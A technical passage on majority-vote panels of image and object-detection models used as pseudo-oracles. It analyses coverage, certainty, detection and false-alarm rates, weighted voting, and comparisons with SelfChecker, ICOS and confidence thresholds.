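A team with labelled inputs can measure how far its models' mistakes overlap. For two models, Rosales and colleagues use the disagreement measure, the share of inputs that exactly one of the models gets right. This differs from the rate at which the models give different labels, because two different labels can both be wrong. Only the rate of different labels can be computed without the right answers.

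Coverage and certainty work for any number of models. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, take them from earlier work on N-version classifiers:

- Coverage is the share of inputs that at least one model gets right.
- Certainty is the share of inputs that all the models get right.

If a vote must pick one of the models' labels, its accuracy can be no higher than the share of cases that at least one model labels correctly, and no lower than the share that all the models label correctly.

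For the two pairs of digit readers above, the measures are:

| | Both models from one method | One model from each method |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 96.75% | 99.25% |
| Certainty | 83.25% | 80.75% |
| Disagreement measure | 13.5% | 18.5% |

With two models, the disagreement measure is coverage minus certainty. Coverage plus certainty equals the sum of the two accuracies, here 180%, so if the accuracies stay the same, any gain in coverage lowers certainty by the same amount. High certainty can mean that both models are good, or that they make their mistakes on the same inputs.

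Coverage is slightly too strict for a majority oracle because it counts an input as uncovered whenever all the models are wrong, even if their labels differ. For example, if the digit reader labels a 2 as a 7 and both comparison models label it as a 1, the check still correctly flags the reader's error.

Nagao and Machida adapted both measures to object detection, where a model must find each object in a picture, draw a box around it and name it. A model may be right about ten objects in a street scene and wrong about two, so Nagao and Machida count errors object by object, including missed objects and boxes around nothing, and average the results over the pictures.

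### Sources of difference

#### Random seeds and training data

The easiest way to get another model is to retrain the same design with a different random seed, which changes, for example, the starting weights or the order of the examples. Nikolaou compared this with training on a different sample, using a synthetic two-class task with 4,096 training examples, about 15% of them mislabeled. The table shows how often two copies gave different answers on new inputs for each learning method.

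| Learning method | Same data, different seeds | Different training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 8.0% | 17.0% |
| Decision tree, full depth | 10.3% | 30.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0% | 29.5% |

For every method in the table, changing the training sample produced at least twice as much disagreement as changing the seed. Nearest neighbour copies the label of the most similar training example, so changing the seed has no effect. The data contain many wrong labels, and models trained on different samples pick up different ones, so the gap would probably be smaller on clean data.

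The models need to train on separate samples. In the common procedure of five-fold cross-validation, each of five models trains on four fifths of the data, so four of them see any given mislabelled example and will tend to repeat the wrong label on similar inputs. Nikolaou recommends disjoint parts, though two models trained on separate halves each have only half as much data. Separate parts also don't help with inputs that are missing from the whole collection.

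#### Architecture and learning algorithm

Nagao and Machida tested seven object detectors on pictures from Carla, a driving simulator that records where every object is. They evaluated all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three. Three detectors, YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, belong to one family.

The pair of YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n had a coverage of 0.855. Adding YOLOv5n raised it to 0.869, but adding FCOS, a detector of another design, raised it to 0.932. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, reached 0.929, far more than all three YOLO models together.

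However, models from different families can still make similar errors. SSD is not a YOLO model, but its pairs with the three YOLO models had coverages of only 0.842 to 0.858, about the same as pairs within the YOLO family. Nagao and Machida attribute high coverage to differences in architecture. That explanation fits most of their figures, but SSD is an exception, and only measuring coverage can show which partner suits it.

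Rosales and colleagues found the same general pattern among image classifiers. They compared three networks of one design, trained with a penalty that pushed their predictions apart, with three networks of different designs trained independently. On ImageNet pictures that the groups classified wrongly, the index of variation among the members' predictions was 0.46 for the first group and 0.51 for the second. Small changes to a design achieved much less. When they drew 11 networks of varying width and depth from one parent network and combined them in every group of three, the groups gained less than 0.04% in accuracy.

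There is less evidence on mixing learning algorithms, such as neural networks and decision trees. Nikolaou formed a consensus from 19 model configurations that included nearest neighbours, trees, neural networks and linear models, then scored six candidate models by how much they disagreed with this consensus and how much their answers changed with the training data. In 225 tests on 15 datasets with artificially added label errors, this method picked the best candidate 187 times, compared with 156 times for checking the candidates on held-out data with equally unreliable labels and 177 times for five-fold cross-validation. So a mixed consensus can be informative, but the experiment didn't isolate how much mixing the algorithms contributed.

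#### Different views of the same input

The votes can also come from one model run on several versions of an input. Nagao and Machida placed five cameras side by side on the simulated car, took 2,000 pictures with each, and ran YOLOv8n on all the pictures. For comparison, they ran five different detectors on the pictures from the centre camera alone.

| Number of cameras or models | Coverage, five cameras and one model | Coverage, one camera and five models |
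|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.956 |

Two models covered as much as five cameras, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the cameras because the right answers were the objects visible from the centre. In a picture taken 60 centimetres to the side, an object appears in a different place or may be hidden behind another. Mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score for detectors that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.206 and 0.243 for the outermost cameras, compared with 0.522 for the centre camera. A second scan of the same form would be a fairer test, since the digits would be the same in both pictures.

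### Accurate voters and diverse voters

Higher coverage doesn't guarantee a better vote. In the simulator, the best single detector, RetinaNet, had an mAP of 0.588. None of the 35 groups of three scored higher when the vote kept only objects that at least two detectors had found. The best group, RT-DETR, RetinaNet and FCOS, scored 0.571. The group with the highest coverage, RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD, scored 0.557. Often at least one of its detectors was right, but not the two needed for a majority.

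Rosales and colleagues obtained a similar result on ImageNet. They trained 14 networks of very different designs and tested all 364 groups of three. When the groups decided by majority vote, choosing at random if all three labels differed, most were less accurate than their best member. Averaging the networks' scores worked better. Groups that scored higher on a measure of disagreement also tended to gain less.

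The disagreement measure is the share of cases where exactly one of two models is right. It cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because one model must be wrong in each of those cases. Two models that are 99% accurate can reach 2% at most, while two that are 80% accurate can reach 40%. A team that picks the models that disagree most will therefore tend to pick weak ones. The same caution applies to Nagao and Machida's advice to extend a pair with a third detector that has low certainty with both, since low certainty may mean that the new detector is right on different objects, or only that it is often wrong.

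In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) examined the problem using networks of unequal accuracy. They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on the same pictures of German road signs. They used half of the 12,630 test pictures to set the weights and the other half for evaluation. They gave less weight to networks that made riskier mistakes. Mistaking a 30 km/h limit for an 80 km/h limit, for example, counted ten times as much as a minor confusion. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126.

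| System | Accuracy | Most serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.37% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Sum of scores, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 |
| Sum of scores, weighted by risk | 98.40% | 11 |

The weighted sum was the best of these, but it classified only about 17 more of the 6,315 evaluation pictures correctly than EfficientNetB0 did and made six fewer of the most serious mistakes.

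Weights are less useful when the networks vote with labels alone. EfficientNetB0 holds more than half of the total weight, so the other two networks can never change the result of such a vote. In a repeat of the experiment with a new split of the test pictures, the weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 alone both scored 98.16%. A majority oracle with these weights would never raise an alarm if EfficientNetB0 were the deployed model.

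The majority vote did worse than EfficientNetB0 because of how it broke ties, not because the networks were diverse. When all three networks gave different labels, Gao and colleagues used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest. They also tried weights suggested by the language model GPT-4o, which were 0.419 for EfficientNetB0, 0.375 for VGG16 and 0.206 for AlexNet. Any two of these weights add up to more than the third, so a weighted vote on labels still follows the majority if there is one, and the only change is that EfficientNetB0 decides when all three differ. This version scored 98.24%, slightly above EfficientNetB0 alone, and classified about 23 more pictures correctly than the vote that used AlexNet to break ties.

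Improving every model can also make a panel less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* raises this possibility for programs that developers debug separately. Debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. In the example of easy and hard digits, suppose further training removes all mistakes on the easy digits and changes nothing on the hard ones. Each model's accuracy rises from 90% to 94.5%, but the detection rate falls from 52% to 20%. Out of 10,000 digits, the deployed model now misreads 550 instead of 1,000. The check still misses about 440 of these mistakes, compared with 480 before, because most of the mistakes that training removed were ones it would have caught.

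At the other extreme, comparison models that guess at random have nothing in common with the deployed model and are no use either. With ten classes, *p* and *q* in the earlier formulas are both 0.1. The detection rate is 0.01 + 8 × 0.01, or 9%, and the false-alarm rate is 9 × 0.01, also 9%, so an alarm is equally likely whether the deployed model is right or wrong.

The most informative figure for choosing a comparison model is its accuracy on the inputs that the deployed model gets wrong. A model that is 92% accurate overall and classifies 70% of those inputs correctly may be a better choice than one that is 96% accurate overall but classifies only 40% of them correctly. The less accurate model's extra mistakes on other inputs cause a false alarm only if another comparison model makes the same mistake. Measuring accuracy on the deployed model's mistakes takes many labelled inputs. For example,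 a deployed digit reader that is 96% accurate makes about 40 mistakes on 1,000 labelled digits. If a comparison model reads 70% of those 40 correctly, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points.

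## Measuring how well the vote finds mispredictions

In their 2023 article on the oracle surrogate, Guerriero and colleagues tested a majority oracle. They trained twelve small image networks, used three automatic checks to judge the networks' answers, and compared the results with the true labels. The checks were the three-network vote described earlier, SelfChecker, and the team's own ICOS, which tests each answer against a list of rules.

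### Twelve networks, three checks

The experiment used three networks for each of four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and ten classes of ImageNet. The networks had 6 to 16 layers and between 6,237 and about 15 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On validation pictures, the MNIST networks were 96% to 97% accurate, the CIFAR10 networks 62.5% to 69.7%, and the CIFAR100 and ImageNet networks 52% to 66%. Each network in turn was the deployed model, and the other two for the same dataset were the comparison models.

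The team imitated real use by drawing a random sample of pictures that the networks had not trained on and hiding the labels. Each sample had 20,000 pictures for MNIST and CIFAR10, 3,000 for CIFAR100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. The team repeated this 30 times and averaged the results. The pictures came from the same collections as the training data, so this part of the experiment did not deliberately shift the data distribution.

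The table gives the detection rate and then the false-alarm rate, in per cent, for eight of the twelve networks.

| Network | Majority oracle | SelfChecker | ICOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 50.4 / 0.4 | 80.0 / 5.3 | 78.4 / 0.8 |
| C (MNIST) | 35.7 / 0.2 | 72.4 / 0.5 | 77.0 / 0.8 |
| D (CIFAR10) | 36.2 / 4.4 | 83.2 / 34.6 | 61.4 / 21.7 |
| E (CIFAR10) | 42.8 / 3.8 | 79.3 / 24.5 | 66.2 / 24.4 |
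| G (ImageNet) | 34.8 / 4.8 | 81.2 / 25.8 | 80.8 / 37.7 |
| H (ImageNet) | 38.5 / 4.2 | 82.5 / 45.4 | 84.4 / 46.4 |
| L (CIFAR100) | 29.5 / 3.9 | 89.0 / 30.7 | 78.4 / 22.1 |
| M (CIFAR100) | 41.7 / 2.3 | 88.9 / 26.1 | 81.7 / 28.1 |

Across the twelve networks, the majority oracle flagged 29% to 50% of the mispredictions and wrongly flagged 0.2% to 4.9% of the correct predictions. For every network, both rates were lower than those of the other two checks.

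Such figures don't show directly which check is better, because any check can catch more mistakes by raising more alarms. One way to compare them is to add random alarms to the vote until it raises as many false alarms as SelfChecker. For network E, this would raise the vote's detection rate from 43% to about 55%, well below SelfChecker's 79%. Conversely, randomly discarding SelfChecker's alarms until its false-alarm rate fell to 3.8% would reduce its detection rate to about 12%. Each check is therefore better than the other at its own false-alarm rate.

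The experiment is also smaller than it looks from its twelve networks and 30 repetitions. There were only four panels of three, so the twelve results for the vote are not independent. The repetitions drew new samples but apparently used the same trained networks, and any two MNIST samples shared about half of their pictures. The repetitions therefore show how much the results vary with the choice of pictures, but not how much they would vary if the networks were retrained.

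The article doesn't list each network's accuracy on these samples, but it can be worked out from F1, a third score that the team reports. F1 is twice the number of detected failures, divided by the number of failures plus the number of alarms. If *e* is the share of wrong answers,

F1 = 2*e* × TPR / (*e* + *e* × TPR + (1 − *e*) × FPR).

Solving this for *e* with the ICOS figures gives accuracies of about 95.4%, 96.7% and 96.0% for the three MNIST networks. At those accuracies, the networks would make about 790 mistakes per sample on average, which matches the number the article reports. For network D, the ICOS figures imply an accuracy of 70%, but the SelfChecker figures imply 58%. The two checks may have used different versions of D, so their rates for that network are not strictly comparable.

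### How SelfChecker works

SelfChecker also takes a vote, but among the layers of a single network. It relies on an earlier finding that a network can reach the right answer in an inner layer and then change it to a wrong one by the last layer. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten 6 that a network labelled 1. One of the network's three inner layers responded as it usually does to a 1, and the other two responded as they usually do to a 6.

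SelfChecker runs the training pictures through the network and records the output of each layer. For each layer and class, it estimates how densely the recorded outputs cluster around each value. When a new picture arrives, each layer votes for the class with the highest density at that layer's output. If at least half of the layers vote for a different class from the network's prediction, SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm. Not every layer is informative, so SelfChecker tries all combinations of layers on validation pictures and, for each class, keeps the combination with the best F1. A final step works out an alternative label and cancels the alarm if this label matches the network's prediction.

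Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten combinations of network and dataset. On average, it caught 60.6% of the mistakes and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the right answers. On CIFAR10, its false-alarm rate was between 0.6% and 2.0%, whereas Guerriero and colleagues measured 24.5% to 34.6% on the same dataset in 2023. But the two teams used very different networks. Those in the SelfChecker study were trained on 40,000 pictures and were 80% to 92% accurate, while those in the 2023 experiment were trained on 24,000 and were at most 70% accurate. A weaker network may separate the classes less clearly in its inner layers, which would make SelfChecker less reliable, but neither team tested this.

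*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) tried to reproduce SelfChecker's original results. The published code included only one of the ten networks, a CIFAR10 classifier with 80.45% accuracy. On that network, SelfChecker caught 1,251 of 1,955 mistakes (64.0%) and raised 239 false alarms on 8,045 right answers (3.0%). The original figures were 61.9% and 2.0%, so the result held up for this network.

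SelfChecker did not work well on other kinds of data. It crashed on tables of numbers, such as records of bank customers, until Pinconschi and colleagues changed how it estimates densities. Even then, it raised alarms on more than 70% of the right answers for most of the twelve bank-customer networks. It was also the most computationally demanding of the three tools they compared. On CIFAR10, it took 32 minutes to prepare and another 23 minutes to check 10,000 pictures, and used up to about 40 gigabytes of memory. The other two tools each finished in under three minutes.

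### From verdicts to an accuracy estimate

Guerriero and colleagues wanted above all to estimate accuracy in use, so they ranked the checks by the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy. With *a* as the actual accuracy, the earlier formula for predicted accuracy gives this gap as the share of missed failures minus the share of false alarms:

predicted − actual = (1 − *a*)(1 − TPR) − *a* × FPR.

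Network D is about 70% accurate, and the vote has a detection rate of 0.362 and a false-alarm rate of 0.044 on it. The vote therefore overstates D's accuracy by 0.30 × 0.638 − 0.70 × 0.044 = 0.191 − 0.031, or about 16 percentage points, which gives an estimate of about 86%.

The same formula, applied to the accuracies implied by F1, shows that the vote overstated the accuracy of all twelve networks, by 1 to 2 points on MNIST, 16 to 19 on CIFAR10, 21 to 26 on CIFAR100 and 27 to 29 on ImageNet. The gap was small on MNIST mainly because the networks made few mistakes that the vote could miss. The vote gave the worst accuracy estimates in the experiment, and the version of ICOS with the more detailed rules gave the best.

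A method can estimate accuracy better and still give more wrong verdicts, because missed failures and false alarms cancel out in the estimate. Out of 10,000 answers from network D, the vote would miss about 1,914 failures and raise 308 false alarms, while ICOS would miss 1,157 and raise 1,516. ICOS's accuracy estimate is only 3.6 points too low, but it gives 2,673 wrong verdicts, compared with 2,222 for the vote.

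The vote could also produce a perfect estimate without improving at all. The gap is zero when

*a* = (1 − TPR) / (1 − TPR + FPR).

With the vote's rates on network D, this happens at an accuracy of 93.5%. If the deployed model were that accurate and the two rates stayed the same, the vote would estimate the model's accuracy exactly while missing 64% of its mistakes.

### Shared mistakes or weak voters

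Guerriero and colleagues attribute the vote's low rates to shared training. They argue that networks trained on the same data tend to agree, so the vote misses more failures than the other checks, but its alarms are more likely to be correct. They didn't test this explanation separately, for instance by training another panel on separate data. The three-model formulas provide a partial test, because they predict what the vote would achieve if the networks' mistakes were independent.

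The two comparison models now have different accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂. With *n* classes and wrong labels spread evenly, *q*₁ = (1 − *p*₁) / (*n* − 1), and likewise for *q*₂. Then

detection rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + (*n* − 2)*q*₁*q*₂

false-alarm rate = (*n* − 1)*q*₁*q*₂.

The article's table of networks gives average accuracies of 61% for ImageNet and 55% for CIFAR100, but its text gives the reverse. The accuracies implied by F1 match the text, so the table probably has the two groups swapped, and the calculation below switches them back. With the values as printed in the table, the predicted detection rates for these six networks would still lie between 29% and 41%.

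The predictions are calculations from the validation accuracies and do not appear in the article. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Accuracy | Detection, predicted | Detection, measured | False alarms, predicted | False alarms, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 96.5 | 93.3 | 50.4 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| B (MNIST) | 96.8 | 93.0 | 40.8 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| C (MNIST) | 96.4 | 93.4 | 35.7 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
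| D (CIFAR10) | 69.7 | 42.3 | 36.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| E (CIFAR10) | 65.7 | 44.7 | 42.8 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| F (CIFAR10) | 62.5 | 46.8 | 41.4 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| G (ImageNet) | 55.2 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| H (ImageNet) | 52.2 | 33.8 | 38.5 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| I (ImageNet) | 57.9 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| L (CIFAR100) | 66.4 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| M (CIFAR100) | 57.8 | 40.1 | 41.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| N (CIFAR100) | 60.2 | 38.5 | 35.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

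#### MNIST

If the networks made mistakes independently, they would catch about 93% of one another's mistakes on MNIST. They caught 36% to 50%, and their false-alarm rates were 18 to 50 times those predicted under independence. The false alarms can't be explained by some wrong labels being more common than others. If B and C made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on only 0.12% of digits (3.2% × 3.6%), so they could outvote a correct A no more often than that, even if they always chose the same wrong label. The measured rate was 0.40%, so the networks must tend to fail on the same digits.

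The false alarms also reveal some of the missed failures. When A and C give a digit the same wrong label and B is right, the vote raises a false alarm if B is the deployed model, but misses A's mistake if A is deployed. The false alarms against B and C therefore show how often exactly one other network repeats A's mistake and the third is right.

For every 10,000 digits, A makes about 461 mistakes, of which the vote catches 232 and misses 229. In about 91 of the missed cases, one comparison network repeats A's wrong label and the other is right. If the networks made mistakes independently, there would be about four such cases. In the remaining 138, either all three networks are wrong or all three labels differ.

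These figures support the claim that the networks share mistakes, but don't show that the training data are the cause. Some digits are so badly written that networks trained on separate data would also misread them, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

#### The harder datasets

The measured detection rates for the nine other networks are close to the predicted ones. Even if the networks' mistakes were independent, the vote would catch less than half of the failures, because two comparison models that are each 60% accurate are both right on only 36% of pictures. Full independence might raise the detection rate for network D from 36% to about 42%. To reach a detection rate of 80%, two independent comparison models would each have to be about 89% accurate.

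Voting can help little either because the programs are weak, even if they fail independently, or because they fail together, even if they are strong. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) separates the two cases by measuring the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain expected if failures were independent. By a similar ratio, the MNIST panel achieved 38% to 54% of the detection rate expected under independence, and the CIFAR10 panel achieved 86% to 96%.

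Despite the close match, the mistakes on the harder datasets may not be independent. False-alarm rates were two to three times the predicted level on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, and 14 to 23 times the predicted level on CIFAR100. Wrong labels that cluster on similar classes could account for much of the excess. The ten-class picture classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. Its next most common mistake was labelling cats as birds, which happened 28 times.

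If half of each model's wrong answers go to the same similar class and the rest are spread evenly over the other eight, two models that are both wrong will choose the same label 28% of the time, compared with 11% if all wrong answers are spread evenly. This alone would multiply the predicted false-alarm rate by about 2.5. On CIFAR100, two networks would have to agree on 14% to 23% of the pictures that both get wrong, instead of 1%, which is plausible because the dataset has several kinds of fish and several kinds of tree.

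Clustering can also raise the detection rate, since an alarm is justified even when the comparison models agree on a wrong label that differs from the classifier's. This may be why the vote did slightly better on ImageNet than we would expect if the networks made errors independently. Pictures that are hard for all three networks would lower the detection rate, and the two effects could partly cancel out. The article doesn't report how often the networks were right or wrong together, so we can't separate the two effects.

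#### The voting rule

Shared training data can't fully explain the low detection rates, because SelfChecker learns from the same data and caught 72% to 89% of the mistakes. In his thesis, Guerriero tested another check, PAOC, that also trains its networks on those data. PAOC first sorts the classes into groups of similar ones, such as the digits 4, 7 and 9. One network assigns the picture to a group, and PAOC raises an alarm if the deployed model's label is not in that group. If the label is in the group, a network trained on that group labels the picture, and PAOC raises an alarm if the two labels differ.

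PAOC caught 58% to 75% of the mistakes on MNIST, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8% to 2.7%. On CIFAR10 it caught 73% to 78%, with a false-alarm rate of 13% to 15%. PAOC detects more mistakes than the majority oracle partly because a single disagreement raises an alarm.

A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that models make the same mistakes. Networks as accurate as A, B and C would agree on about 93% of digits even if their mistakes were independent. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) compared fifteen models. Pairs that used the same kind of features gave different labels for only 17% of the test samples, and pairs that used different kinds did so for 22%. The study concludes that models with the same kind of features are largely redundant, but its measure of agreement includes answers that both models got right.

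### The confidence baseline

The 2023 experiment by Guerriero and colleagues didn't test the simplest alternative, which is to flag every answer whose highest label probability falls below a threshold. It used these probabilities only in some of ICOS's rules. A classifier normally gives each label a probability, so the threshold check needs no other network and very little extra computation. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have found that more elaborate methods rarely detect mistakes better.

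Xiao and colleagues considered the probabilities unreliable. In one CIFAR10 network, 75% of the wrong answers had a highest probability above 70%, and 63% had one above 80%. Such probabilities are poor estimates of how likely an answer is to be right, but they may still separate right answers from wrong ones. If most right answers score above 99%, for example, flagging those below 95% could catch many mistakes. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* was similarly overconfident, with an average highest probability of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%. Its probabilities still detected mistakes better than a measure of how far a picture's features lay from those in its training data, and combining the two made detection worse.

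However, a confidence threshold can't catch mistakes that the network makes with high confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for signals that could catch them and found that many measures based on a network's features repeat the information in its confidence. A comparison model might do better, since it can be unsure or right where the deployed model is confidently wrong. To test this, one would set the confidence threshold to raise as many false alarms as the vote, then count the mistakes each check catches and those only the vote catches. To beat the vote on network D, confidence would have to catch more than 36% of the mistakes at a false-alarm rate of 4.4%.

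No one appears to have repeated the 2023 comparison in 2025 or 2026, with or without this baseline. Its networks were weak even when it was published, since Xiao and colleagues had reported 92% accuracy on CIFAR10 two years earlier. Three networks of that accuracy would catch about 85% of one another's mistakes if they made them independently. The MNIST results suggest that a real panel would catch far fewer, because accurate networks often share their remaining mistakes.

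## Where false alarms come from and what they cost

Two 2023 papers by Guerriero and colleagues appear to disagree about false alarms. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* says that pseudo-oracles "typically suffer from a high number of false positives". The other paper compares three checks on twelve networks, and in it the majority oracle never flagged more than 4.9% of a network's right answers.

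The remark is about pseudo-oracles in general, and the other two checks in the comparison had false-alarm rates of up to about 46%. But most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low, as in the example of the invented digit reader.

### Base rates

Network B was the most accurate of the three MNIST networks, at 96.8%. It would misclassify 320 of 10,000 digits and classify 9,680 correctly. The table applies the detection and false-alarm rates that Guerriero and colleagues measured for this network. The last row uses the majority oracle's rates but assumes the network is 99.5% accurate.

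| Check | Accuracy of the deployed model | Detected failures | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 96.8% | 268 | 927 | 22% |
| Majority oracle | 96.8% | 130 | 69 | 65% |
| Majority oracle | 99.5% | 20 | 71 | 22% |

SelfChecker's false-alarm rate was 9.6%, yet nearly four in five of its alarms were false. For the majority oracle, about one alarm in three was false. If *e* is the share of wrong answers,

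precision = *e* × TPR / (*e* × TPR + (1 − *e*) × FPR).

When the classifier is 96.8% accurate, the share of the majority oracle's alarms that flag real failures is 0.032 × 0.408 / (0.032 × 0.408 + 0.968 × 0.0071), or about 0.65. At 99.5% accuracy, it is 0.005 × 0.408 / (0.005 × 0.408 + 0.995 × 0.0071), or about 0.22. The vote's alarms would then be no more reliable than SelfChecker's are now, even though the vote itself had not changed, because there would be far fewer failures to detect and almost the same number of false alarms.

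At these rates, half of the majority oracle's alarms are false when the deployed model is about 98.3% accurate. Half of SelfChecker's alarms are already false when the model is only 89.7% accurate.

Conversely, when a classifier is often wrong, most alarms can be justified even if many correct answers are flagged. On network E, a CIFAR10 classifier with an accuracy of 65.7%, SelfChecker flagged 24.5% of the correct answers, a much higher rate than on network B. But about a third of the network's answers were wrong, so about 63% of the alarms were justified. For the majority oracle on the same network, the figure was about 86%.

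Some papers report the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, which equals one minus precision. Guerriero's 2020 poster, *Testing of ML systems, the oracle problem*, uses this rate to compare the majority oracle with a forerunner of ICOS. The poster also reports "recall", another name for the detection rate. Its formula for recall is correct, but its explanation in words describes a share of the detections, which would be precision. Before comparing such figures across papers, it helps to check whether the denominator is the number of right answers, wrong answers or alarms.

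### When two models outvote a better one

In a vote of three, false alarms are most likely when the deployed model is the best of the group, because it then avoids more of the mistakes that the other two share. In the 2023 comparison, the most accurate network in each group of three had the highest false-alarm rate. For ImageNet and CIFAR100, this assumes that the article's table swapped the two groups' accuracies, which seems likely. On CIFAR10, networks D, E and F had false-alarm rates of 4.4%, 3.8% and 2.9%, the same order as their accuracies. This pattern is what we would expect, but four groups are too few to establish a rule.

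In *Identification of Spurious Labels in Machine Learning Data Sets using N-Version Validation*, Mues, Gerard and Howar discuss the danger that two similar networks will keep overruling a third. Their three networks labelled each pixel in a road image as the car's own lane, another drivable area or background. They scored each network by intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and reference label overlap divided by the total area they cover. PSPNet scored 0.840, well ahead of DeepLabv3 at 0.737 and FCN at 0.733.

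FCN and DeepLabv3 agreed with each other on 98.1% of pixels, while PSPNet agreed with FCN on 96.3% and with DeepLabv3 on 96.2%. Ignoring any pixels with three different labels, these figures imply that PSPNet, the best of the three networks, was outvoted on about 2.8% of pixels, compared with 0.9% for FCN and 1.0% for DeepLabv3. PSPNet was therefore in the minority about three times as often as either of the others. Mues and colleagues considered the difference in agreement too small to cause problems, but they did not report how often PSPNet was right when it was outvoted.

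Upgrading only the deployed model can also create false alarms. Suppose all three digit readers misread a scrawled 9 as a 1. The vote passes this answer, so it is a missed failure. If the company then replaces the deployed reader with a better one that reads the 9 correctly, the two old readers still answer 1 and outvote it, which raises a false alarm. The 99.5% row in the table above is based on the same false-alarm rate as before the upgrade, so the real precision could be even lower.

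In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon (2019) objected to using several networks as an oracle, based on experience with DeepXplore. Comparing the networks flagged several correct inputs as failures and missed some real failures because all the networks gave similar labels. Sekhon added that many tasks lack several accurate implementations to compare, and that the same experts may have built the ones that exist, with the same methods and the same errors.

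Shared mistakes can cause both problems, as with the MNIST networks. Sekhon gave no counts for either problem, so we can't tell from the objection how serious they are. Lacking a better oracle, Sekhon then used the same one to evaluate a new way of testing networks. The oracle classed 483 of 550 test inputs as failures, but an unknown number of those may be false alarms.

### Inputs with more than one reasonable label

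Some false alarms come from inputs that have no single right answer. Liem and Panichella counted how often their four ImageNet models disagreed with the official labels. The models gave 200 answers for the 50 validation pictures labelled "laptop", and 114 of those answers were "notebook". If the deployed model answers "laptop" for one of these pictures and both comparison models answer "notebook", the disagreement counts as a false alarm when checked against the official labels, even though all three models describe the picture correctly.

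A team can prevent this kind of false alarm by counting votes for the two labels together, but someone has to decide which labels to merge. Liem and Panichella searched WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, for synonyms among the thousand ImageNet labels. The search returned 11 pairs, but some were not synonyms, such as "corn" and "acorn" or "harp" and "harmonica".

Merging labels doesn't help when a label's meaning depends on the situation. In the driving pictures, the car is sometimes halfway between two lanes, and it is unclear which is its own. Mues and colleagues found 256 pictures where swapping the labels for the car's own lane and the other drivable area in the majority's answer reduced disagreement with the reference label by at least one percentage point. Many of these pictures show a car changing lanes.

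People who label pictures can also resolve the same ambiguity differently. In two similar pictures of a three-lane one-way street, one reference label marked the whole street as the car's own lane, while the other marked the lanes separately. The networks' majority vote treated the whole street as one lane in both pictures. A deployed model that separated the lanes in the second picture would be outvoted even though it matched the more precise label.

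### When the alarm is right and the reference label is wrong

In an evaluation, an alarm counts as false if the deployed model's answer matches the reference label. But if the label is wrong, the matching answer is wrong too, and the alarm may be justified. Counting justified alarms as false makes the measured false-alarm rate too high. For example, if 10 of the 69 false alarms on network B came from wrong labels, the majority oracle's precision would be 70% rather than 65%.

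Mues and colleagues used a majority vote to find wrong labels. They trained their three networks on road pictures from BDD100K, a large public collection, and compared the majority's answer with the reference label for each pixel of other pictures. They counted a picture as strong agreement if the two matched on at least 93.5% of pixels, because some disagreement always occurs along the edges of objects. The suspicious groups included 159 pictures that were labelled entirely as background in the reference but in which the majority detected drivable road, and 61 with the reverse mismatch.

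In one picture of a roundabout, the reference label marked the whole visible road as the car's own lane, while the majority labelled the other lane and the exits as other drivable areas. Mues and colleagues judged the majority's answer better and called the labelling error potentially deadly. If a deployed model had learned to copy the reference label here, the check would raise a correct alarm, but the evaluation would count it as false.

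Wrong labels can also make the vote seem to miss failures. In one of Liem and Panichella's pictures, all four models predicted "baseball" with a confidence of 1.0, but the official label was "bucket", a less prominent object also in the picture. An evaluation would count each model's prediction as an error and the lack of an alarm as a missed failure.

Neither team checked all the suspicious pictures by hand, so we don't know how many labels were wrong. The vote can help identify labels to review, but it shouldn't replace them automatically. In the three-lane street, for example, Mues and colleagues preferred the reference label, which separated the lanes, over the majority's answer. Networks trained on inconsistent labels may learn the more common convention even when it is less accurate.

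### Harmless differences between programs

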